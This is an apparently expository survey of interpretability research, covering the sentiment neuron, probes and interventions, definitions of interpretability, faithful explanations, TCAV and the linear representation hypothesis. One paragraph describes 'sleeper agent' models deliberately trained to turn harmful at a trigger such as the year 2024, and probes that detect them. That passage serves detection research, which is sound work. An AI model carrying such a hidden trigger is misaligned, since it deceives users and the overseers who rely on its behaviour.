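# Limits of Mapping Neural Network Internals onto Human-Understandable Concepts

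## What it means to read a network through human concepts

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on numbers adjusted by a training process rather than on rules written by a programmer. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how the inner workings of such networks turn input into output. Most of its explanations match something inside a network with a concept people already had. For example, researchers report finding the part of a language model that corresponds to refusal or to plural nouns, or the part of a chess program that corresponds to the safety of the king. This approach has had successes, but it assumes that networks and people divide up the world in similar enough ways. The usual way of training a network does not require it to use human concepts, although some researchers build networks that must work through a list of them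 chosen in advance.

### Layers, activations and tokens

A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose each word in "The soup was cold" is one token. The model replaces each token with a list of numbers; for "cold" the list might start as (0.2, −1.1, 0.7). The four lists then go through a stack of layers, each a fixed set of arithmetic operations. In a transformer, the dominant design for current language models, each layer computes an update to each list and adds it to that list. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains that the list at any depth is therefore the sum of everything the earlier layers have contributed. Some of these updates carry information from one token to another. After several layers the list for "cold" might be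 (1.4, −0.3, 2.0), and it may now reflect that the cold thing is a soup.

The list at one layer for one token is an activation. A single position in the list is a unit, or neuron. The numbers above are invented, and real activations have thousands of entries.

Anyone who has a model's files can compute each of these numbers exactly. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) observe that this calculation describes the network's behaviour as completely as one could hope, yet researchers do not count having it as understanding. They compare this to neuroscience, where biologists have mapped all the connections in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, but the map alone does not explain how the worm works. The full calculation is too long for a person to keep in mind. People need a shorter statement that also holds for inputs no one has tried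 yet, such as "this number falls when the text is a complaint". But a statement can also be too broad. It may be true that a chess program "doesn't mind giving up material for a positional advantage", but Hewitt and colleagues think this is too thin to help anyone control the program or decide when to trust it. Concepts are attractive because they are shorter than the full calculation and more specific than such broad statements.

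### The sentiment neuron

In a well-known early case, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) of the AI company OpenAI trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews, as reported in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. The network used an older design than the transformer, with a single layer of 4,096 units that it updated after every byte of text (roughly, every character). The researchers trained it only to predict the next byte and gave it no labels showing which reviews were favourable.

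The researchers then took the values of the network's 4,096 units at the end of each text and trained a simple classifier on them to sort texts into positive and negative. They penalised the classifier for relying on many inputs, and noticed that it needed surprisingly few. On film reviews from the website IMDB, the values of one unit formed two separate clusters, one for negative reviews and one for positive. A cut-off on this unit's value alone classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, against 92.88% for all 4,096 units. The unit's value also changed sensibly over the course of a text. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), a blog post on the same work, tracks it through the phrase "about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film". It shows a negative update after "lost" and a larger update at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" expresses no feeling by itself.

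The name "sentiment neuron" conflates four things: a human concept, a feature, a label and a machine concept. Sentiment is a human concept, meaning a distinction that people can grasp and apply to new cases, usually with a word for it. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) counts a concept as human if even one person uses it and can communicate about it, so the set of human concepts grows; a century ago it did not include "smartphone". The unit is a feature, meaning something that an interpretability method picks out of the activations before anyone has named it. (Later methods mostly look for features spread over many units. Some look for directions in the space of activations, which is how networks represent features according to the "linear representation hypothesis". Others use a second network called a sparse autoencoder.) The word "sentiment"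 is the label researchers gave the unit. The machine concept is the distinction that the network stably represents and uses in its computation, whatever that turns out to be. Barez and colleagues allow for such concepts by defining a concept as a reusable unit of information that need not have any natural human description. They use "feature" more narrowly, for a structure already tied to a concept.

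A label is a hypothesis that the machine concept and the human concept coincide. Hewitt and colleagues grant that "sentiment" is not a bad label at first glance, but they propose writing the machine's version as sentiment with a subscript M, as a reminder that it probably differs systematically from the human one.

The concept that Radford and colleagues' sentiment unit tracks may be closer to "how favourable the last stretch of text is" than to "whether the reviewer liked the film". In most reviews the two agree, which is why the sentiment label works as well as it does. In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) appended the word "Wonderful" to every test item in a standard collection of sentences from film reviews. The accuracy of a classifier that used the network's final state fell from 91.76% to 52.17%, about chance. Appending "Terrible" instead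 lowered it to 72.16%. On full-length IMDB reviews, one extra word made little difference, but ten had much the same effect as one had on the single sentences. The problem nearly vanished when the researchers averaged the network's state over the whole text instead of taking it at the end. Their classifiers used all 4,096 units, so the result bears on the sentiment unit only indirectly, but it fits Radford and colleagues' description of that unit as a running estimate of *local* sentiment.

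### Two overlapping sets

In a 2022 keynote at the machine learning conference ICLR, Google DeepMind researcher Been Kim described the things humans can represent and the things machines can represent as two overlapping spaces, each with a large region of its own, according to AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022). Interpreting a model through human concepts then means finding a partial mapping between those concepts and the model's own. A machine concept is given the name of a human concept when the two match closely enough.

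Human concepts and a network's concepts certainly overlap. The sentiment neuron is one sign of this, since the training data carried no sentiment labels. Another comes from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself. Kim and collaborators found a broad range of human chess concepts in its network, such as whether a player can capture the queen. Since AlphaZero never saw a human game, those concepts presumably came from the demands of chess itself. But the border of the overlap is less sharp than two circles suggest. Hewitt and colleagues expect that careful inspection would reveal differences even between concepts that seem to match. Whether two concepts count as a match depends on how much difference one can tolerate, and a company that sorts product reviews can tolerate more than someone who checks a model for dangerous intentions.

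The mapping can fall short in three ways:

- Some behaviour may have no explanation in terms of any named concept. The Amazon model also had to spell, punctuate and produce plausible product names, and a label on one unit leaves the work of the other 4,095 untouched.
- People may have concepts with no counterpart in the model. When the Amazon model did less well on Yelp's reviews of businesses, Radford and colleagues suggested that hospitality, location and atmosphere matter there and do not come up in reviews of products. They did not test this explanation.
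- The model may have concepts with no human counterpart. Kim's example is the 37th move in a game that AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Commentators found the move very strange, and it turned the game.

In the last example, Hewitt and colleagues say only that AlphaGo *may* have had a general concept behind the move, and that people have yet to understand it. A surprising move is behaviour that suggests a machine concept but doesn't isolate one.

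Kim has also described what happens when researchers treat M and H as the same set. In a 2023 talk, *Alignment and Interpretability*, Kim recalled that the field, Kim included, spent years on saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly drove an image classifier's decision. In 2018, Kim and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers. Its predictions became random guesses, but the saliency maps looked virtually the same. The maps had made sense to the people looking at them, who took this as evidence that the maps described the network.

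### Reading information out, and showing that the network uses it

Two kinds of test don't rely on whether an interpretation looks sensible. The first uses a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a human-labelled property from activations. To probe for past tense, for example, a researcher collects sentences whose tense is known, runs them through the model, and saves the activation *h* at one layer for each. The researcher then trains the probe to find weights *w* and an offset *b* that make the score *w·h* + *b* high for past-tense sentences and low for the rest, and tests it on new sentences. The classifier that led to the sentiment neuron was a probe like this.

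If a probe does well, the information can be read from the activations, but the model may not use it. Barez and colleagues point out that an activation can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. The probe may also have learned to detect something that is only correlated with the property, such as word frequency instead of part of speech. A very flexible probe can find patterns in noise. Researchers can partly guard against this last problem, though not against leftovers, by training the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracting its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. If the difference is small, the probe's own capacity may explain its success.

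For those one needs an intervention: change an activation and observe what changes downstream. Ablation removes something from the activation, steering adds something, and patching copies in an activation from a different input. One form of ablation, amnesic probing, starts from a trained probe and deletes exactly what that probe responds to, by the formula

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

If *h* is (2, 1, 3) and *w* is (1, 0, 1), then *h·w* is 5 and ‖*w*‖² is 2, so the formula subtracts 2.5 times *w* and leaves (−0.5, 1, 0.5). The probe's weighted sum is now zero. If the model then performs worse at some task, it was probably using the information the probe had found, though deletion is seldom precise and can also damage related information.

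Radford and colleagues intervened on their unit by holding it at 1 or −1 while the network generated text. Holding it at 1 produced favourable reviews ("Best hammock ever!"), and holding it at −1 produced mostly complaints. The negative samples sometimes contained positive sentences, perhaps because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. This experiment is much better evidence for a machine concept near sentiment than the 92.30%, because it shows that the unit affects the network's output in the task it was trained for.

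Donnelly and Roegiest's results appear to point the other way. When they deleted the sentiment neuron from the outside classifier's inputs, accuracy on the film-review sentences went from 91.76% to 91.87%. Classifiers built on 100 randomly chosen units usually beat one built on the sentiment neuron alone. Freiesleben requires that a representation respond to instances of the concept and that removing it take away the concept's role in the prediction. Freiesleben cites this work as a case where removing a seemingly meaningful neuron has little or no effect on a model's performance. The experiment shows that information about sentiment is spread over many units, but because the language model itself stayed intact, it doesn't show how the network would write reviews without this one.

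A probe can read a concept from activations that don't affect a network's output, and can miss it in activations that do. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could read the count accurately from the tokens for image patches that showed objects, but patching those tokens' activations no longer affected the model's answer. In the middle layers, patching flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared the features a probe relied on with the features that most affected the model's output. Ablating features in both groups flipped the output far more often than ablating the same number of features that only the probe relied on.

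Interventions can also mislead. If an ablation changes nothing, the network may hold the same information elsewhere. Successful steering may have changed several things at once, so it is evidence of influence but does not yet explain the mechanism.

Probes can still be useful for tasks such as detection, which require only that information be readable from a network's activations. Barez and colleagues describe work by Monte MacDiarmid and others on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had deliberately trained to turn harmful at a trigger, such as a prompt that gives the year as 2024. A probe built from generic pairs, in which an assistant answers yes or no when asked whether it is doing something dangerous, separated inputs with the trigger from those without it almost perfectly. It needed no examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. However, researchers had planted that behaviour,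 and MacDiarmid's explanation is that triggered and ordinary activations were so far apart that many different probes would have distinguished them.

### Why the match matters for safety

People define the risks they worry about in human terms. Deception, for instance, means roughly an intention to make someone believe what is false. A developer can test a model's behaviour for deception, but tests cover a limited range of situations, so they can reveal a capability but cannot prove that one is absent. Developers therefore also want to examine the model's internals. However, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar et al., 2024) points out that neural networks are "in no way constrained to use human-like concepts". Training usually rewards a network for its outputs, and the network can use any internal distinctions that produce good ones.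 As a result, the features a model relies on may not translate well into concepts people can understand. The paper considers this problem most serious where AI systems outperform humans.

A mismatch between human concepts and a network's own affects some methods more than others. A probe for deception learns whatever separates examples that people have labelled deceptive from other examples. If the model sorts situations differently from people, the probe may detect familiar cases but miss others that matter just as much. Methods that search a network for chosen human concepts will also miss any concept no one thought to look for. Anwar and colleagues therefore suggest that methods which start from the network and look for its most influential concepts, without a list drawn up in advance, may be more appropriate.

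## Interpretability as explanation in terms a person understands

One widely used definition of interpretability includes human understanding. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to ...". They adapted the wording from a dictionary and conceded that a formal definition of "explanation" remains elusive. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) adopts the definition with much the same caveat.

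Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted to replace the habit of judging interpretability by intuition, which they summed up as "you'll know it when you see it". Some researchers showed that a system was useful in practice and concluded that it must be interpretable somehow. Others declared one kind of model interpretable, such as a linear model with few inputs, and then searched for the best model of that kind. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought intuition was a reasonable first test, since people are the right judges. But it cannot settle comparisons, such as whether a model that relies on a few input variables is easier to understand than one that relies on a few typical examples.

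The definition assumes that an explanation has a human audience, and seems to assume that this audience already has the terms it needs. It does not require the explanation to be true of the model. Critics have found problems with all three points, although the original paper replies to several of these objections.

### Why anyone needs an explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim think some systems do not need to be interpretable. People accept software that sorts letters by postal code without an explanation of its decisions, as they do other systems whose mistakes have no serious consequences or that have been studied and tested enough to trust. They think the need for explanation comes from *incompleteness*, meaning that designers cannot write down everything they want from the system and so cannot optimise or test for all of it. Incompleteness differs from ordinary uncertainty because engineers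 can calculate how uncertain an estimate of a missile's position is, but cannot do the same for a requirement they left out.

They describe five situations of this kind:

- In science, people want knowledge, and they have no complete way of stating what knowledge is.
- In safety, nobody can list every scenario in which a complex system may fail.
- In ethics, a notion such as fairness may be too abstract to encode, and a system may have biases that no one considered in advance.
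- The formal objective may be a stand-in for the real one. A clinical system may aim at lower cholesterol and ignore whether patients will keep to the treatment.
- Two goals, such as privacy and accurate prediction, may conflict in ways that people have to resolve case by case.

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) had given nearly the same reason for needing interpretability, which is that a model's formal objective can fail to match the real consequences of using it. One of Lipton's examples is a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. The pattern was real, because these patients received more aggressive treatment. But if a hospital used the model to decide whom to treat first, patients with asthma would get less treatment and the pattern would no longer hold. The model's accuracy on past data doesn't reveal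 this problem, but a doctor who reads "asthma lowers risk" can see it at once.

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Krishnan questions whether interpretability is needed. Krishnan finds the notion unclear and argues that people want it for the sake of other things, such as justified belief in a system's outputs or protection from discrimination, which they can often get in other ways. Doshi-Velez and Kim had already granted part of this, noting that research on privacy and fairness flourished without interpretability once researchers had formal criteria. I think the rest of their case for interpretability holds where nobody knows what to test for. For example, a hospital could have checked how its model treated asthma patients only if someone had thought to test for asthma.

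### Three kinds of test, and the units of an explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort tests of interpretability by how close they come to actual use.

- *Application-grounded* evaluation puts real users on the real task. If a system explains diagnoses, researchers measure whether doctors diagnose better with it, ideally in comparison with explanations written by other people. This gives the strongest evidence and costs the most.
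- *Human-grounded* evaluation uses a simpler task, often with people who are not experts. In "forward simulation", for example, a person sees an explanation and an input and has to predict the model's output.
- *Functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no people. Researchers measure a stand-in for understandability, for instance by showing that their method yields models with fewer inputs than other methods do. Such a result means little unless someone has already shown, with human subjects, that the stand-in tracks understanding.

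The test should match the claim, so a paper claiming that its method will help doctors should report an experiment with doctors or on a closely related task.

They also call the basic units of an explanation *cognitive chunks*. A chunk can be a raw input, a typical example, or a derived unit such as "chair" for a collection of pixels. They hypothesize that the form and number of chunks, and the way they combine, affect how well people can use an explanation. People also differ in the chunks they have. A clinician may group autism and ADHD as developmental conditions, while someone else sees two unrelated diagnoses. When researchers label a unit in a network "sentiment", they give the reader a chunk by using one familiar word in place of a pattern in thousands of numbers.

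### One word for several abilities

Lipton's main complaint is that "interpretability" refers to several different properties. Lipton separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which extracts useful information from a trained model without necessarily showing how it works. Transparency takes several forms. A model is *simulatable* if a person can step through the whole calculation in reasonable time, and *decomposable* if each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure, for instance whether it provably reaches a unique solution.

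A model can have one of these properties and lack another. A linear model with thousands of inputs is not simulatable, and a compact neural network may be easier to follow than a very deep decision tree. Even a readable part of a model can mislead. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weakened immunity. Lipton concludes that any claim about interpretability should be based on a specific definition.

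Doshi-Velez and Kim largely agree, and they propose using data to find out how many properties there are. They imagine a table with real tasks as rows and explanation methods as columns, where each cell records how well people did. Statistical methods could then identify a few underlying factors that explain the results. They admit that filling in the table would be expensive.

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher raise a different objection in *What Is Interpretability?* (2021). They argue that complexity does not make a neural network inexplicable. Standard accounts of scientific explanation still apply to it, and the difficulty is that people may not understand the resulting explanation. For them, interpretation means using one explanation to produce another that is easier to understand. The 2017 definition, the ability "to explain or to present in understandable terms", does not separate explanation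 from interpretation. Its defenders can easily accept this correction, since the goal is still an explanation that a person understands. But the correction makes it easier to see that the understandable explanation can leave out parts of the full one.

### Do readable models help people?

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether the abilities people associate with interpretability occur together. They ran four experiments with 3,800 participants in total and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the results. Some saw a model with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one with eight. Half of those with a model could see its weights, and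 for the other half it was a black box. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so only the model's presentation differed.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people each went through ten practice apartments and then twelve test apartments. For each test apartment, those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The group with the visible two-input model was clearly best at guessing the predictions. But on ordinary apartments, this group followed the model no more closely than the group with the eight-input black box did, even though participants would have been more accurate on average if they had copied the model. The researchers had chosen a sample size that gave them an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference between these two groups, so they probably did not miss a large effect.

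The last test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its estimate was far too high. Participants who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than participants who couldn't see them. A second experiment with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels gave the same result.

A third experiment, with 1,000 people, did not find that visible weights made people worse at correcting the model. Participants in that experiment had estimated every price before they saw the model. The researchers suspected that a screen full of numbers had distracted people in the earlier experiments from the apartment's odd layout. In a fourth experiment, with 800 people, they showed half the participants a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Visible weights again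 made people worse at correcting the model when they did not see the message, but made no significant difference when they did.

These results count against treating understandability as one quantity. Forward simulation is one of the tests Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested, but success at it did not make people better at catching mistakes, which is a main reason for wanting explanations. Still, the experiments covered one simple kind of model, one task, and lay participants with little time. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also point out that they designed the misleading apartments by reading the model's weights, so transparency did help experts who were looking for errors.

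### Whose terms?

"A human" in the definition could be anyone. In *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) argue that most methods don't account for this enough. The word "intraepithelial" may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but meaningless to a patient. Researchers also often take their concept labels from existing datasets, and a user may understand those labels differently.

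Marconato and colleagues therefore model the person explicitly, as an observer with a vocabulary of their own. They ask when the person could transfer names from this vocabulary to the variables inside a machine. Imagine a set of knobs, one for each human concept, and a display of the machine's variables. The person turns the "size" knob and watches what moves. If a variable responds to size and to nothing else, and moves steadily in one direction as size increases, the person can safely call it "size". In symbols, each machine variable *M* must have the form

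M = μ(G, N)

where *G* is a single human concept, *N* is independent noise, and μ on average only rises or only falls as *G* increases.

Many researchers aim for a weaker property called disentanglement, which requires only that each variable depend on at most one factor. A variable can meet this requirement and still be hard for a person to understand. If sizes 1, 2, 3 and 4 produce the values 3, 1, 4 and 2, the variable depends on size alone, but a person adjusting it would struggle to recognise that it represents size.

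A variable can also contain information that its name doesn't describe. In one of the paper's examples, a network learns variables for the shape and size of a figure from labelled images. A classifier given only those two variables can predict, better than chance, which corner of the image the figure is closer to. The variables therefore also contain information about position, so an explanation that refers only to "shape" and "size" would be misleading, even though both labels fit the training examples.

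This account extends the 2017 definition more than it refutes it, since Doshi-Velez and Kim had already listed the user's expertise as a factor. Because it also starts from the person's vocabulary, it inherits the problem that a machine variable matching nothing in that vocabulary gets no name.

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, have a more practical complaint: existing definitions give a designer nothing to act on. They propose that a model *m* is interpretable to a user *h*, given a translation τ between the model's terms and the user's, if

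τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every input x.

In their example, which contains only the digits zero and one, a model receives two numbers indicating whether a digit is a one and whether it is red, and decides whether the digit is even. For the input (0, 0) it outputs 1, which translates as "even". A person who first translates the input gets "not a one, not red", infers that the digit is a zero, and also concludes "even". If the model's translated output matches the person's conclusion for every input, the model is fully interpretable to that person. If they match for only some inputs, it is partly interpretable.

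Realistic models have far too many possible inputs to check each one. Even a picture of only 100 black-or-white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰. Barbiero and colleagues conclude that a designer should make the model compress its input into a few concepts and base its decision on those. With ten yes-or-no concepts, the decision step has only 1,024 combinations to check. This approach depends on having concepts that preserve everything relevant to the task, and they acknowledge that an incomplete set limits what the model can do.

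One defence of the older definition is that Doshi-Velez and Kim aimed to evaluate explanations, and their three kinds of test give a researcher a next step. For networks that are already trained, Barbiero and colleagues point to probes and sparse autoencoders as ways to search for a translation into human terms, but researchers then have to show that the translation is correct.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

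An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces the person who receives it, and *faithful* if it is true of the model. The 2017 definition mentions the audience but not faithfulness. In one of the tests suggested alongside it, people choose the better of two explanations, and they could choose one that is appealing but false.

How plausible an explanation seems depends largely on what the reader already believes. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) gives the example of a model in which the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones. This rule is easy to follow, but nobody who knows about weather would believe it. If a network really used the rule, a faithful explanation would have to include it. A method that favours explanations people find sensible would tend to filter out such rules.

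Lipton warned that explanations can be plausible but wrong. He discusses a system in which one model learns to choose actions in a game and a second learns to put the strategy into words. Researchers trained the second model to reproduce human players' explanations, so its output may sound right without describing the first model's decisions. Lipton compares this to college admissions, where officials may attribute decisions to "leadership" or "originality" when those decisions reflect racial or gender discrimination.

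Doshi-Velez and Kim could best reply that forward simulation offers some protection, because people who rely on a false explanation should sooner or later predict the wrong output. But this checks only what the model does on the inputs tested. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call such agreement between an explanation and the model's outputs *behavioural* faithfulness. (Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability that looks for causal mechanisms inside networks.) They ask for a stronger property, *explanatory* faithfulness, which an explanation has to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer.

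Suppose a network adds two-digit numbers, and someone explains that it adds the units, carries, and then adds the tens. The explanation could predict every answer correctly even if the network had memorised all the sums. Testing the network on three-digit numbers would reveal the difference. This case is important for safety because people want explanations largely to predict what a model will do in situations they have not tested.

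Even an explanation that aims at truth has to suit its audience, because faithfulness cannot replace understandability. A complete printout of a network's activations would be perfectly faithful to them but would not help anyone understand the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this, and describe a good explanation as a compression that helps people understand. They also accept that the right degree of precision depends on the purpose. A guarantee about a critical system needs a closer match than a rough attempt to steer one. They also hold that every explanation contains some human theory. A researcher who uses a sparse autoencoder, for instance, has already assumed that features are directions and that few of them are active at once.

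### When people lack the terms

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the belief that faithful and understandable explanations exist the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, and in its weak form, they can understand most of it. A counterexample would be an "alien concept", one that matters to the model's computation but that people could not understand however it was explained. A concept that nobody understands today is not necessarily alien, because the principle allows for people to have plenty of time, good explanations, and aids such as external memory.

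The principle resembles the result that any universal computing machine can simulate any other. Perhaps minds above some threshold can likewise understand any explanation that another such mind can. But nobody has defined the threshold, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they offer no arguments that the principle is true. They present it as something the field needs, because mechanistic interpretability could not succeed if most of a model's important concepts were beyond human understanding. That need is a reason to investigate the principle, but it is not evidence that the principle holds. The weak form may also be too weak for some purposes, because the behaviour people cannot understand might include the behaviour they most need to check.

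The 2017 definition does not strictly require terms that people already have. Doshi-Velez and Kim mention that an explanation can define a new chunk out of simpler units and then use it. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), they and other researchers measured how much this burdens readers. Participants read sets of rules about which foods imaginary aliens preferred or which medicines suited them. The study used aliens so that no one could rely on prior knowledge. In the experiments on new concepts, the rules contained one, three or five recurring combinations of conditions. Each participant answered some questions in which every combination was named and defined at the top, and others in which the rules spelled it out wherever it occurred.

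Named concepts slowed people down by about 8 seconds per question in the food version and 13 in the medical one, although the researchers had expected names to save time. Each additional concept, named or not, added about 6 seconds. New concepts slowed readers more than longer rules or repeated conditions did, but didn't significantly affect accuracy. The analysis covered only 117 people across the two versions, and they saw each set of concepts briefly. A word that someone uses every day for years might be worth the effort of learning, as technical terms are in medicine.

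Every new concept in that experiment was also a short combination of conditions the participants already understood. A network may rely on a distinction that has no such short definition. Kim later argued for inventing new words for such distinctions. The 2017 definition leaves open whether people could learn to use such a word correctly or would have to accept the error of using the nearest familiar one.

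## Concepts as directions in activation space

A label such as "striped" can describe a network's internals only if something inside the network corresponds to it. Researchers usually look for a direction in activation space. They treat the activations of a layer's units as the coordinates of a point, so a layer with two units gives points on a plane, and a layer with thousands of units gives points in a space with thousands of dimensions. A concept direction is an arrow in this space, and the further a point lies along it, the more strongly the concept should be present.

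Suppose a layer has two units and the direction for "striped" is (0.6, 0.8), an arrow of length 1. We read an activation along this direction by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results, so the reading for (2, 1) is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The activation (4, −3) has entries of larger magnitude, but its reading is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. Neither unit represents stripes by itself, because the direction combines the two.

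### From examples to a direction

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), a method for building such directions. They treated an interpretation as an imperfect mapping from a network's activations to human concepts, as in Kim's later picture of two overlapping spaces.

To test whether an image classifier relies on stripes to recognise zebras, a researcher takes these steps:

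1. Collect photos of striped things and a second set of random photos.
2. Run both sets through the network and save the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two groups. Its boundary is flat: a line if the layer has two units, a plane if it has three.
4. Take the vector perpendicular to this boundary that points to the striped side. This is the concept activation vector, *v*.
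5. For each zebra photo, compute how fast the network's score for "zebra" changes as the activation moves along *v*.
6. Work out the share of zebra photos for which the score rises. This share is the TCAV score.

The quantity in step 5 is a directional derivative,

S = ∇h · v

where *h* is the zebra score and ∇h lists how much it changes per unit of each coordinate. If ∇h is (1, −0.5) and *v* is (0.6, 0.8), then S is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so a small push towards stripes raises the score. If S is positive for 85 of 100 zebra photos, the TCAV score is 0.85. Only the sign matters here, so an S of 0.2 counts as much as an S of 20.

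A positive S means that shifting the activations towards stripes changes the network's output, at least for very small shifts, so TCAV tests more than an ordinary probe does.

Any two sets of photos yield some direction, even if both sets are chosen at random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with different random photos, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. The concept "dotted" had seemed important for zebras in one layer of an image classifier, but it failed this check.

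In two widely used image classifiers, TCAV showed that red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras. It also showed that "female" mattered for aprons, although nobody had trained the networks on gender labels. To check such results against a known answer, Kim and colleagues wrote captions into pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks, each on a version with a different share of wrong captions. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions then showed how far it relied on the picture itself. For cabs and cucumbers, the TCAV scores closely tracked this accuracy. Fifty people also looked at saliency maps for two of the networks and judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

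They also applied TCAV to a network that grades eye damage from diabetes on a scale from 0 to 4. For grade 1 (mild), TCAV gave a high score to a type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2 (moderate), which was consistent with the network often grading mild cases as moderate. The doctor they consulted wanted the network to give these aneurysms less weight.

A direction also reflects whatever else its examples have in common. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a direction for "CEO", pinstripes came first, probably because photos of CEOs tend to show suits. TCAV also cannot establish that a network represents a concept as a direction, because the method fits a direction either way.

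### Forms of the hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis holds that neural networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. An early sign came from word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent single words. The vector for "queen" lay close to the vector for "king" plus a fixed step from male to female. But Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point out that such results depended heavily on the test. One well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one collection and fewer than 30% in a larger one.

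The survey traces the popularity of the current version to Elhage and colleagues, who wrote in 2022 that neural networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. "Feature" here covers any property or relation that researchers try to measure or change. In 2024, Smith pointed out that this claim has two readings:

- In the strong form, networks represent *all* the features they use as directions.
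- In the weak form, they represent *some* of them as directions.

A single counterexample refutes the strong form, the claim that all features are directions, but no number of counterexamples can refute the weak form, the claim that some features are.

Park and colleagues gave the hypothesis a more exact form for concepts with two values, such as male and female. They start from pairs of words that differ only in the concept, such as "king" and "queen". Lee and colleagues describe three versions:

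- *Subspace*: the differences between the two words in each pair all lie in one shared subspace, which in the simplest case is a single line.
- *Measurement*: a linear probe can read the concept.
- *Intervention*: adding a fixed vector to the activation changes the concept.

The added vector *v* should also not change unrelated concepts. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) writes this condition as Pr(z | ℓ + αv) = Pr(z | ℓ), where ℓ is the activation, α scales *v*, and *z* is an unrelated attribute. For example, adding a male-to-female vector should not change whether the next word is English or French.

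Park and colleagues proved that the three versions fit together if angles are measured in a suitable way. At its last step, a language model scores each possible next token by multiplying the final activation, entry by entry, with a vector for that token and adding up the results. If the activation is (2, 1) and the token's vector is (1, 3), the score is 5. Halving the first entry of every activation and doubling the first entry of every token vector changes these to (1, 1) and (2, 3), but the score is still 5. Such a change alters the angles between vectors without altering the model's output, so the output can't determine which directions are perpendicular. Park and colleagues choose a measure, the *causal inner product*, that makes concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently. Under this measure, the same direction can be used both to read a concept and to change it.

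Because such choices matter, *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same. The experimental support for Park and colleagues' geometry has also weakened. They found that independent concepts were nearly perpendicular, but later work showed that random vectors in high-dimensional spaces are too.

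The proof relies on the step that turns activations into token scores, so it covers only the last layer. Experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle of a network. In one 28-layer model, both probes and steering worked best at the 15th layer. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem and warn against citing the proof to support claims about earlier layers.

### Evidence for directions

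Linear probes can read many properties from language models, including the sentiment of a film review, the latitude and longitude of a place, and the release date of a book. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), Marks and Tegmark found a direction for truth that separated true statements from false ones across topics and datasets. This makes it less likely that their probe had picked up a peculiarity of a single dataset.

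Interventions support the hypothesis more directly. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) reports that erasing a linear subspace removed most of a model's information about whether a verb is singular or plural. In two language models, changing the activation within the subspace also precisely controlled at least one concept in the next word.

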